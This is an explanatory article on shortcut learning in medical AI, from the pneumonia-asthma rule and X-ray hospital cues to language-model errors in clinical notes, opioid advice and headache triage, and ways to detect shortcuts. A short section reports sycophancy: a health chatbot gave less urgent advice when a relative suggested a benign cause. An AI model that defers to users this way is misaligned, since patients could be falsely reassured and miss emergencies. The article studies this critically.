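The researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that those at low risk could take antibiotics at home and those at high risk would go into hospital. They built eight kinds of statistical and machine-learning model from 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352, using what doctors knew when each patient first arrived. One of the project's rule-learning papers, *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, used data from a database of 772,000 patients admitted to 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988.

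One method produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, explains why in his slides. Doctors regarded these patients as being at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. People with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. As a result, they died less often than other patients.

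The reason for the treatment looked protective because the treatment worked. This is the reverse of confounding by indication, in which the treatment itself looks harmful.

Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 6% die with intensive care, but 18% would die if doctors sent them home. The records contain only the first two figures, so a model trained on them predicts a 6% risk for asthma patients, which is correct as long as they get intensive care. If a hospital used the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it would send home the asthma patients, and their death rate would triple.

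The model's estimate goes wrong because the hospital uses it to change the treatment policy. Better data about patients on arrival would not solve this, because intensive care comes after the prediction and the records contain few asthma patients who went without that care.

No patient was sent home because of the asthma rule. A neural network was the most accurate method, but Caruana's team judged it unsafe for patients and chose logistic regression instead. They could read the asthma rule in the rule-based model but could not see whether the neural network had learned something similar.

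*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to pneumonia risk with a more readable kind of model, a generalized additive model. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient, so a doctor can look at asthma's contribution by itself. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana said that such models were often as accurate as more complex ones.

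The new model also showed a lower risk for patients with chest pain or heart disease, apparently because they, like asthma patients, got prompt and careful treatment. The rule-based method of the 1990s had not learned rules about either condition, so nobody had noticed these patterns. Caruana believes the old neural network had learned them too, according to the abstract of another talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (AAAS).

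Researchers could see the asthma rule in the rule-based model and the patterns for chest pain and heart disease in the newer model. The neural network probably learned some of these patterns too, since it was trained to match the same outcomes, but this is a guess. The explanation that intensive care caused the asthma pattern also rests on medical knowledge rather than an experiment, because it would be unethical to test it by sending asthma patients home.

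### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Shortcuts can also come from where staff made a record. As described earlier, a doctor's choice of X-ray machine can reveal that the doctor suspects a coronavirus infection. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, a 2026 paper, DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays could exploit confounding factors rather than signs of the disease.

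A model could learn such a shortcut if its images of patients with and without a disease come from different hospitals. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, and hospital B supplies 1,000 of patients without it. Any feature that identifies the hospital, such as the style of the text printed on the image, also identifies the diagnosis. A model that recognizes the hospital will score 100% in training and on test images set aside from the same two hospitals. If hospital A then starts to X-ray everyone who arrives, and 10% of them have COVID-19, the model will call all of them infected and be right about only 10%.

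Unlike in the painkiller example, the developers create this association when they combine the collections, so neither disease nor treatment has to cause the cue. The association would exist even if both hospitals gave the same treatments and X-rayed the same kinds of patients.

DeGrave and colleagues examined how the models reached their answers. Their result is not evidence that a hospital relied on the models or that the models harmed a patient.

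The 2026 paper also describes earlier work in which the accuracy of pneumonia detection varied substantially between hospital systems. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut. Hospitals differ in image quality and in how sick their patients are, so even a model that uses only the lung area of the image could be more accurate at one hospital than at another.

*SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, mentions examples from other kinds of scan. One is a link between the identity of the scanner and labels for hip fractures. Another is models that outline organs, whose errors vary with the patient's sex and age and with the scanner's manufacturer. The paper warns that the problem could spread as developers build on large pre-trained models. If one of these models has learned to encode the scanner, every diagnostic tool built on it can pick up the same cue.

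### Beer, refried beans and knee X-rays

In most of these cases, the disease also leaves real signs, so it is hard to tell how much a model relies on the shortcut. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, avoided this problem by choosing questions that should be impossible to answer from a knee X-ray.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer or refried beans. The more than 25,000 X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The models were ResNet18s, a small, standard type of image network. They reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans, according to the passage of the paper that Medical Independent (2025) quotes.

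Some news coverage made this sound more impressive than it was. Dartmouth Health's own announcement called the results "highly accurate," but an AUC of 0.63 means the model would correctly rank a random pair of patients, one who avoids beans and one who eats them, only 63% of the time. It is still surprising that the model did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The models did not find traces of beer in people's knees. Eating and drinking habits vary between regions and between groups of people, and so do hospitals, X-ray machines and bodies. A network could work out where an X-ray came from, or whether the patient was a man or a woman, and use that to guess what the patient drinks:

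- region → clinic and X-ray machine → image
- region → diet

The researchers argue that the problem goes beyond clues to race or sex. According to Healthcare in Europe, Hill said the network could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray. This shows that the images contain information about equipment or procedures that has nothing to do with the patient's knee. It does not show how much of the beer prediction came from this information rather than from visible traits such as sex, age or weight.

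Standard ways of inspecting a network may not reveal the problem either. Researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 article on how people describe AI, notes that the bean model also produced saliency maps, but they were spurious. A map can highlight a plausible part of the knee even when the prediction makes no medical sense.

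The shortcut is much easier to establish here than in the sepsis case, because no medical explanation could account for the result. But the task is artificial. Hill and colleagues built the models as a warning to other researchers, and nobody used them to treat patients. Their result shows how easily a network can learn a link of this kind, but not how often models for real diagnoses depend on one.

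## Do language models used as medical assistants fail this way?

Language models sometimes fail this way. In several tests, they gave the answer that usually fits a situation even when the prompt ruled it out, or inferred something about a patient from words that merely tend to appear alongside it. None of the studies described below tested Everitt's painkiller example, so the evidence comes from related tasks. Some of the errors also have other explanations.

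A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained mainly to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text. It therefore learns about patients from what people have written about them, rather than from one assistant's user records. If most people in those texts who take a painkiller have just fallen ill, the model can learn the same association as the model in Everitt's example. But the texts also describe people who take painkillers every day for chronic pain, so it may also have learned about that exception.

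### The user can state what has changed

A language model, unlike a classifier with a yes-or-no column for painkillers, can read the new user's remark about the prescription. That remark is enough to work out which mechanism has changed. If the model still treats the painkillers as evidence of an infection, it has failed to use information it had.

With the invented numbers used earlier, the remark should lower the estimated risk of infection from 88% to 47% for a user with a fever, and from 36% to 7% for a user without one. A model whose estimate doesn't change at all is still using the shortcut.

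Many users won't say why they take a painkiller. The language model then has no more information than the classifier, but it can reply with a question. In the clinic where 30% of patients have a standing prescription, a patient who has a fever and takes a painkiller has a 67% risk of infection. About half of these patients have the prescription. The risk is 47% for them and 88% for the rest, so asking patients why they take painkillers would show which figure applies.

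A model can give a wrong answer without relying on a shortcut. It may lack the medical knowledge, may have answered without requesting a missing fact, or may be following a user's suggestion. Tests that change only one detail of a case are more informative. They show whether the model keeps its old answer when the new detail should change it, or changes its answer when the detail should make no difference.

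### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

The "Surgeon's Dilemma" is a well-known puzzle from the 1970s in which a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people fail to consider. *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) changed the puzzle to state outright that the boy's father was the surgeon. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother.

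The researchers made a similar change to a standard case in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the new version, the parents have already agreed to the transfusion. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where some of the researchers work. The team ran each question 10 times on seven models, according to a passage of the paper that Mind Matters (2025) quotes. The paper's abstract names one of them, ChatGPT-o1, a model from late 2024.

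This test is the closest to Everitt's example because the prompt contains the fact that makes the usual answer wrong. Missing medical knowledge can't explain the transfusion error, since it takes no medical training to understand that the parents have agreed. The surgeon puzzle is less clear, because a person who knew the original might assume that the user had misquoted it and answer the question they thought was intended.

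The results probably overstate how often a model would make the mistake in the painkiller example. The surgeon puzzle has circulated for decades with the same answer, so a model may have seen it many times in nearly the same words. The link between painkillers and infections has no such standard wording. Soffer and colleagues also chose their cases to illustrate the problem, so the share of wrong answers is a poor guide to how often models get ordinary medical questions wrong.

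### Drug use inferred from alcohol

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, tested a more routine task. Hospital notes often include a short social history covering things like work, smoking, alcohol and drugs. The researchers asked models to read these notes and classify each patient's drug use as current, past, or none or unknown. They then counted how often a model answered "current" or "past" for notes that recorded no drug use.

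Llama-3.1-70B, an open model released in 2024, made this mistake in 66.2% of the notes that recorded alcohol use, compared with 28.8% of those that didn't. For smoking, the figures were 61.1% and 29.8%. The task was to report what was written in the note, so these were errors even though, as with painkillers and illness, the association may well be real. If people who drink or smoke are more likely to use drugs, drinking or smoking would be reasonable evidence for guessing that a patient uses them.

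The comparison is between different patients, so notes about drinkers might mislead a model for reasons other than their references to alcohol. When the researchers deleted those references from the same notes, the error rate fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. The references therefore caused some of the errors, but deleting them closed only 11 points of the 37-point gap. Other differences between the notes, such as references to smoking, could account for the rest.

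The 28.8% error rate is for notes without recorded alcohol use, so an alcohol shortcut can't have caused most of those errors. The model was poor at the task when given only instructions.

Sakib and colleagues tried several ways to improve the prompt, including a warning to judge each factor independently and never assume that one behaviour implies another. The table shows the share of notes in which Llama-3.1-70B wrongly reported drug use.

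| Prompt | Alcohol use recorded | No alcohol use recorded | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| Three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 |
| Warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 |

Every prompt reduced errors, but most reduced them about equally in both kinds of note, so the gap stayed almost as wide. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed it most, by about 10 points. With the warning, the model made far fewer errors overall but was still over seven times as likely to report non-existent drug use for a drinker. A developer who tracked only the overall error rate would miss this difference and conclude that the warning had largely worked.

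Medical training did not remove the association either. Llama3-Med42-70B, a version of Llama adapted for medicine, made the error in 66.9% of notes with recorded alcohol use and 16.2% of those without, even when given three examples. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, helped more. It cut a smaller Llama model's error rate from 73.1% to 32.4% in notes with alcohol use and from 37.4% to 12.2% in the others, narrowing the gap from about 36 percentage points to 20.

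The gap between error rates in notes with and without smoking matters more than the overall error rate. Another model, Qwen-72B, wrongly reported drug use in 53.1% of notes that recorded smoking and 53.2% of notes that didn't, so there is no sign that smoking caused its errors.

The researchers also found that Llama-3.1-70B made the error more often for men (71%) than for women (54%) when the note recorded alcohol use, and they suggest that the model used gender as a cue. This evidence is weaker because they compared different men and women instead of changing the gender in the same note. Qwen-72B made the error less often for men (61%) than for women (68%).

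### Pain treatment and demographic labels

Researchers can also test a model by adding a detail to a patient's description that should make little difference to a decision. For *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,000 short descriptions of patients in acute pain, half of whom had cancer, and two doctors checked its work. Each description had 34 versions, one that called the person only "patient" and 33 that added a label such as "Black", "low-income" or "unhoused". Ten models answered 10 questions about each version, which gave 3.4 million answers.

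| Share of cases in which the models recommended opioids | No label | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain without cancer | 38.0% | 36.2% (low-income) | 41.0% (unhoused) |
| Cancer pain | 79.5% | 77.2% (non-binary) | 85.0% (Black and unhoused) |

The clinical facts were identical, so the labels must have caused the differences, but the differences are small. The paper's abstract gives recommendation rates above 90% for some groups with cancer, but the highest average across the ten models is 85%.

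The paper also reports that, for patients without cancer, the label "Black and unhoused" multiplied the odds of an opioid recommendation by 1.73, but raised the overall share of cases with that recommendation by only about three percentage points. The first figure probably seems much larger because it compares versions of the same case. In many cases the recommendation is the same whatever the label, so a large change in a few borderline cases can produce a small change overall.

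The labels had much more influence on judgements about the person. On a scale from 1 to 10 (best) for how well the patient would follow treatment, the models gave an average of 7.4 without a label and 4.7 for patients labelled unhoused. They classed psychological stress as affecting the pain in 71% of unlabelled cancer cases and 90% of those labelled unhoused. One might expect stereotypes to affect these judgements most, because a description of an injury or a tumour contains plenty of information for choosing a drug but little about the patient's stress or reliability.

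Some of this may be defensible, since living on the street is stressful and a doctor would consider whether a patient can store medicine safely or return for a check-up. The combination of answers is harder to defend. The models rated unhoused patients as more likely to misuse drugs and also recommended opioids to them more often. They rated low-income patients as riskier too, but recommended opioids to them *less* often. A consistent rule for how risk should affect treatment wouldn't produce both patterns, though separate associations with each label could.

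A 2024 study found no such effect. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini recommended the same opioid treatment regardless of the patient's race or sex, according to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*. The researchers took 40 real cases and varied the patient's race and sex, which gave 480 versions for each model. This result is compatible with Omar's, because differences of around three points would be easy to miss in a study of that size, and the largest effects in Omar's study came from being unhoused, which the 2024 study didn't test.

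Studies with the same design have found larger effects on other decisions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes another study led by Omar, which used 1,000 emergency-department cases. Nine models recommended a mental-health assessment about six to seven times as often for some groups labelled LGBTQIA+ as for others, and recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, ten models assessed 100 invented patients with digestive complaints on 30 June 2025, and their mental-health referrals also varied with the label.

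The effect of changing a patient's demographic label can be harder to interpret for diagnosis, because many diseases are more common in one sex or income group. The arrow from demographics to disease in Everitt's graph represents this. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 evaluation of Chinese models, found that changing a patient's demographics affected the diagnosis that experts preferred in 58% of cases for Qwen and Baichuan, and in 26% for a third model. A model that ignored demographics would often be less accurate, so probably only part of this sensitivity is a shortcut.

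### A thousand simulated headaches

The largest of these tests on headaches is *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, which Auger and Scott, neurologists at Imperial College London, published in March 2026, before peer review. They tested GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, and the smaller GPT-5-mini.

The researchers picked one of 33 headache and facial-pain diagnoses for each simulated patient, generated symptoms that met the official criteria for it, and filled in other details at random. A scripted doctor then asked questions, and another language model wrote the patient's answers in different styles, from terse to rambling. The transcripts covered all, 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the information needed for the diagnosis. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini read each transcript, listed possible diagnoses, and answered questions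 about tests, drugs and follow-up.

When given complete histories, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 84.9% of the time. Missing information made the advice much worse. In the first row below, unsafe advice means telling patients with conditions that threaten life or sight to look after themselves or wait for a routine appointment.

| | GPT-5.2, all information | GPT-5.2, 20% | GPT-5-mini, all information | GPT-5-mini, 20% |
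|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies given unsafe advice | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |
| Declined to decide about a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |

The second and third rows show that the models barely reacted to having less information. They were allowed to answer that it was inappropriate to decide about a scan or a lumbar puncture (a test of the fluid around the spinal cord), but they rarely did, even when most of the history was missing. They also didn't list more possible diagnoses.

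#### Common headaches are easy to get right

Both models always included the correct diagnosis for migraine, tension-type headache and trigeminal neuralgia (nerve pain in the face), no matter how little information they had. For meningitis and bleeding around the brain, each model's success rate was 50% or lower when it had only 20% of the information.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the models listed about five diagnoses each time. A program that put migraine and tension-type headache on every list would score 100% for both without reading the transcript, much like the rule "always a painkiller". Their scores with complete histories show that the models did read the transcripts, but when they had little information, they seem to have fallen back on common diagnoses.

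Auger and Scott explain this as pattern matching, in which a model treats a symptom that nobody mentioned as one the patient doesn't have. That would be a kind of shortcut. Most written case reports would mention a sudden, terrible headache if the patient had one, so leaving it out is good evidence that the patient didn't. But in these transcripts, a symptom often went unmentioned only because the doctor hadn't asked about it.

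Auger and Scott's experiment doesn't establish this explanation, because removing information also changes what a sensible reader should conclude. Every transcript ended with a normal neurological examination. With most of the history gone, some of the emergencies may have looked like ordinary headaches, and in ordinary practice nearly all such headaches are harmless. The simulation gave all 33 diagnoses equal weight, so emergencies were far more common than at a general practice. A safe assistant should still ask more questions or advise the patient to see someone soon, because missing an emergency does far more harm than an unnecessary visit. The error may therefore come from how the models weigh those harms rather than from a misleading association. Auger and Scott say that doctors, unlike the models, become more cautious when information is missing, but they did not test doctors on the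 same transcripts.

#### Painkillers in the simulation

The questions about drugs closely resemble the prescription version of the painkiller example. Doctors generally shouldn't treat headaches with opioids such as codeine. GPT-5.2 recommended codeine in 0.8% of cases, but GPT-5-mini did so in 16.1%. GPT-5-mini recommended it to 9.5% of patients when it had their complete histories, and to 21.7% when it had 20% of the information.

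GPT-5-mini also gave codeine to patients over 70 (19.0%) at least as often as to those under 30 (13.1%), although codeine is riskier for older people. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model gave codeine less often to older patients, as it should have.

When GPT-5-mini had 40% or less of the information, it recommended indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for a third of the patients with bleeding around the brain, for whom the drug may be dangerous. It recommended indomethacin about as often for these bleeds as for two rare headache disorders for which the drug is the standard treatment. GPT-5.2 never recommended it for a bleed.

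These results suggest that GPT-5-mini prescribes painkillers more often when given less information. But the questions about drugs allowed only "yes" or "no", so neither model could reply with a follow-up question. The test also covered just two drugs. It can't show whether either model would suggest an ordinary painkiller such as ibuprofen for every headache, or would recognize a patient who already takes too many painkillers.

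#### Errors that may not be shortcuts

According to the paper's abstract, both models advised against 100% of lumbar punctures for bleeding around the brain when histories were incomplete. This figure appears to rest on very few patients. Among the cases where the test was due, GPT-5.2 advised against it in 12.5% and GPT-5-mini in 18.8%. Those percentages and their wide margins of error are consistent with two and three mistakes in 16 cases. If so, only a few of the 16 patients could have had incomplete histories.

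Both models also failed to recommend a lumbar puncture for any patient who had signs of raised pressure around the brain from idiopathic intracranial hypertension. They recognized the condition but did not recommend the test that confirms it, even with a complete history. Two possible explanations don't involve a shortcut. The models may not know enough about how doctors manage the condition, or they may have answered "no" because doctors normally scan the brain before doing a lumbar puncture on such a patient.

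GPT-5.2 gave unsafe advice to 23.5% of the women and 7.3% of the men who had an emergency. This difference is also hard to interpret because, as in the study of hospital notes, the men and women were different patients, with different illnesses and different amounts of missing information. Changing only the stated sex in each transcript would show how much of the difference it caused.

Differences in recommendations by age are partly justified. GPT-5.2 recommended a CT scan for 88% of patients over 70 and 38% of those under 30. Auger and Scott call this a bias, but they also note that doctors usually scan patients over 50 with migraine to rule out other causes, so treating all ages alike would be a mistake.

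### Questions that models don't ask

The models in the simulation could not ask the patient questions, whereas a chatbot can but often doesn't. In *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here’s What I Found*, the physician Bobby Dubois describes telling ChatGPT that he had a severe headache. It never asked his age, how the headache had started, or whether he'd had one like it before. In one answer, it suggested lying down in a dark room, which could have been disastrous if he had been bleeding into his brain.

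The answers improved when he volunteered these details, and also when he began by telling ChatGPT to ask all its questions first. It could evidently ask sensible questions, but didn't unless prompted. This is one doctor's informal trial of an unnamed version of ChatGPT, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

A larger study by Bean and colleagues supports the same conclusion. About 1,300 people used AI models to decide what to do in 10 invented medical situations. According to Dubois, the models gave correct advice on how urgently to seek care only about 43% of the time. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the user's first message left out important details. Missing details can cause errors even when the model isn't relying on a shortcut. If the user in the painkiller example never mentions the prescription and the assistant never asks, even an assistant that reasons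 perfectly would overestimate the risk of infection.

Medical assistants can also make mistakes when they have all the relevant details. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, 60 complete written cases. According to Dubois's summary of the study, published in February 2026, the service judged the urgency correctly in 35% of the non-urgent cases and 48% of the urgent ones. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it recommended an outpatient appointment instead of emergency care.

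### Agreeing with the user

Some of the cases in that study included a relative's opinion, such as a husband's view that the problem was probably a muscle strain. In those cases, ChatGPT Health tended to treat the problem as less urgent. Dubois attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what the user seems to believe.

Sycophancy could make a model look better at Everitt's painkiller example than it is. The user in the example offers a correct, innocent explanation for the painkillers. A model that accepted any innocent explanation would give this user good advice without working out what the prescription means for the diagnosis.

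The same model could fail badly with a slightly different user. Suppose someone who takes painkillers every day for headaches writes that today's headache came with a stiff neck and confusion, but that it is "probably just the usual". The new symptoms are evidence of an infection, although the daily painkillers still are not. The painkillers may also be hiding a fever. A model that simply agrees would reassure this user too and could miss meningitis.

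## When can a shortcut be detected, and by which tests?

A test can reveal a shortcut only if it includes people for whom the misleading association fails. Developers usually test a model on held-out patients, whose records they set aside before training. In the painkiller example, these patients have the same habits as the users in the training data, so the shortcut works for them too.

A stronger shortcut can raise a model's score. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues trained models to find pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They then removed some images of older patients without the condition and younger patients with it, which made age a better clue, and trained new models. The average AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901, but the new models' error rates varied much more with age.

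### Records without exceptions

The training users in the painkiller example include 200 ill people who took no painkiller and 900 well people who did. Researchers can use these exceptions to work out how illness and painkillers each affect fever.

Now suppose there were no exceptions, so that all 1,000 ill users took a painkiller and none of the 9,000 well users did. Fever appears in 40% of the ill and 5% of the well. At least three explanations fit these records equally well:

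- Illness alone would cause a fever in 90% of people, but painkillers reduce this to 40%.
- Illness causes a fever in 40% of people, and painkillers have no effect.
- Painkillers cause a fever in 40% of people, and illness has no effect.

If every ill person in a set of records took a painkiller and no well person did, a model that diagnosed illness from painkiller use alone would be right every time, both in training and in any test on similar records. Only a test that included ill people who took no painkiller, or well people who took one, could reveal the shortcut.

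Statisticians call data like these unfaithful to the causal graph. In faithful data, every arrow leaves a statistical trace, so two variables are unrelated only where the structure of the graph makes them so. Here the graph has an arrow from illness to fever. But everyone who took a painkiller is ill, so once we know about the painkiller, knowing about the illness adds nothing to a prediction of fever:

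P(fever | painkiller, illness) = P(fever | painkiller)

The records look just as they would if the arrow did not exist. Carey and colleagues call this a "causal edge without statistical dependence", where an edge is an arrow, and use it to explain why a game-playing agent failed when a coin was moved from its usual position. They conclude that nobody can learn the causal graph from such data. That is true of the data alone, but pharmacologists already know that common painkillers lower a fever, and a trial in healthy volunteers would quickly rule out the third explanation.

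Real records usually contain some exceptions, but a few exceptions are weak evidence. If only 5 of the 1,000 ill users had skipped the painkiller, any estimate of how often untreated illness causes a fever would be based on those 5 people.

In the original training records, 80% of ill users took a painkiller. Even with many exceptions, these records don't show whether that figure reflects biology or a habit that could change. Finding out takes medical knowledge or records from another source.

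### A second hospital with different habits

Suppose all the users in the training data came from one hospital. At a second hospital, 30% of ill patients and 30% of the others take painkillers. As at the first hospital, 10% of patients are ill, and illness and painkillers affect fever in the same way. The table shows 10,000 patients at the second hospital, with the first hospital's risks for comparison.

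| Record | Ill | Well | Risk at second hospital | Risk at first hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and painkiller | 120 | 135 | 47% | 88% |
| Painkiller, no fever | 180 | 2,565 | 7% | 36% |
| Fever, no painkiller | 630 | 315 | 67% | 31% |
| Neither | 70 | 5,985 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Among patients with a fever, those who have taken a painkiller are more likely to be ill than those who haven't at the first hospital, but less likely at the second. No model given only fever and painkiller use can estimate the risk of illness correctly at both hospitals.

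The pattern of the disagreement suggests that the painkiller is the cause. For people who took one, the odds of illness at the second hospital are an eighth of those at the first, with or without a fever. For people who took none, the odds are 4.5 times as high at the second hospital as at the first. If the only difference were that illness was more common at the second hospital, all four odds would be higher there by the same factor.

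Researchers can also compare the mechanisms one by one across the two hospitals. At both, 40% of ill patients who took a painkiller had a fever, compared with 90% of ill patients who did not take one. But painkiller use differs, with 80% of ill patients and 10% of well patients taking one at the first hospital and 30% of both groups at the second. To make this comparison, researchers need to know who was really ill at each hospital and that painkillers affect fever.

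*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formally defines a "core" feature as one that has the same distribution in both settings among cases with the same label, and a "spurious" feature as one that does not. Painkiller use is spurious by this definition, but so is fever, because 50% of ill patients have a fever at the first hospital and 75% at the second. Fever is stable across the hospitals only when we compare people with the same painkiller use. Researchers who check one feature at a time could therefore discard a useful symptom.

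The second hospital is informative only because its painkiller habits are different. Hospitals with the same habits would produce the same four risks, no matter how many were tested, which country they were in or what equipment they used. The second hospital also needs enough patients. Among 200, only about five would have both a fever and a painkiller on record, which would make it hard to tell a 47% risk from an 88% risk.

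Researchers often don't know which shortcut to look for. Some tests can reveal one that nobody suspected, while others only check whether a model relies on a cue that researchers have already specified.

### External validation

In external validation, researchers test a finished model on patients from a place that supplied none of its training data. In the invented example, the AUC would fall from 0.94 at the first hospital to 0.72 at the second. Researchers would see this drop even if they didn't suspect that the model was using painkillers as a shortcut.

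A hospital could still miss the problem by choosing the wrong measure. At the 30% threshold, the model catches 930 of the 1,000 ill patients at the second hospital, compared with 980 at the first. A hospital that counted only the infections caught would see little change, although false alarms would more than double, from 1,305 to 3,015.

A fall in performance doesn't show what caused it. Epic's sepsis model did much worse in Michigan than its developer had reported, but part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. And if two hospitals share a habit, a model that relies on it may perform equally well at both. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts*, question the common assumption that tests on outside data capture the failures a model will have in real use. They compare the results of such tests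 with specific failures already documented in question-answering models.

External validation also requires correct diagnoses for the new hospital's cases, which can be expensive to obtain. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes a way to estimate accuracy without them. Researchers take many pairs of models and count how often each pair gives the same answer, right or wrong, on familiar cases and on new ones. If these two rates fall on a straight line when plotted against each other, the models' accuracies should fall on roughly the same line. Researchers can then use the line to estimate a model's accuracy on new cases from its accuracy on familiar ones.

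The method is least reliable when there is a shortcut to find. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement between models matches accuracy almost perfectly when the data contain no spurious correlation, but exceeds accuracy when they do. This is probably because models with the same shortcut make the same mistakes. For example, two models that both rely on painkillers would agree about nearly every headache patient, but both would be wrong about many of them.

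### How an average can hide failing patients

In many published tests, the models that do best on familiar data also do best on new data. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line", because plotting one accuracy against the other gives roughly a straight line. Some researchers take it as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can appear on average even when most of the new cases don't follow it. An invented example with three models shows how.

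| Accuracy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Second hospital, 400 patients for whom the shortcut works | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Second hospital, the other 600 patients | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| Second hospital, all 1,000 patients | 66% | 70% | 73% |

Model 3 has the best average at both hospitals, so a developer would choose it. But it is the worst of the three for 60% of the patients at the second hospital.

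#### The method

Salaudeen and colleagues' method, OODSelect, searches for such cases without any information about what they have in common. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning data from a different source than the training data.) It has four steps:

1. Train many models of different designs on data from the first source, and measure their accuracy on held-out data from that source.
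2. Run every model on the new data and record which cases each one gets right.
3. Choose a number of cases, S, and search for a set of about that size in which the models with higher accuracy on the first source have the lowest possible accuracy relative to the others.
4. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

The third step gives each new case j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and minimizes

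correlation(accuracy on first source, accuracy on selected cases) + λ × (S − sum of s_j)²

The correlation is calculated across models and ranges from −1 to 1. A negative value means that models with higher accuracy on the first source tend to do worse on the selected cases. The second term keeps the number of selected cases close to S, and λ controls how strictly it does so. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% for the final check.

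#### What the study found in chest X-rays

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormal finding. The training images came from four public collections pooled together, and the 71,433 test images came from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single institution. The table gives the correlation for sets of images chosen in three ways.

| Images selected | Chosen by OODSelect | Chosen at random | Most often misclassified |
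|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Across all the images, models that did better on the first source also did better on the new one. But on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, models that did better on the first source tended to do worse on the new one. Random subsets of the same size showed no such reversal, so the smaller number of images doesn't explain it. Image difficulty doesn't explain most of it either, although the correlation was also negative on the 5,000 images that models most often got wrong.

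A correlation based only on the models' rank order gave similar results, so the finding did not depend on a few unusual models. It also held, though less strongly, when the researchers searched with one family of network designs and checked the result on another.

The size of the reversed sets varied widely across other data sets. In microscope slides of possible tumours, Salaudeen and colleagues found a reversed set of 35,000 images among the 129,838 from one hospital and one of 60,000 among the 146,722 from another. In a collection of drawings and photographs of everyday objects, the largest reversed set contained only 250 of 3,929 images.

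The 2024 paper *Accuracy on the wrong line* describes one way that the usual positive relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can reverse across a whole data set. Models learned to recognize digits whose colour was a misleading clue. When some training labels were wrong and the models fitted all of them anyway, models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on new data. The positive relationship returned when the labels were correct or training stopped early. Medical models could show the same reversal, because labels in medical records are often wrong, as in the chest X-ray collection whose labels came from written reports.

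#### What it says about patients

The reversal did not come from a different overall rate of disease, since 39% of X-rays in the selected set had no finding, compared with 38% in the full collection. But the selected set differed significantly in sex, race, support devices and pleural conditions (which affect the lining around the lungs). Models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

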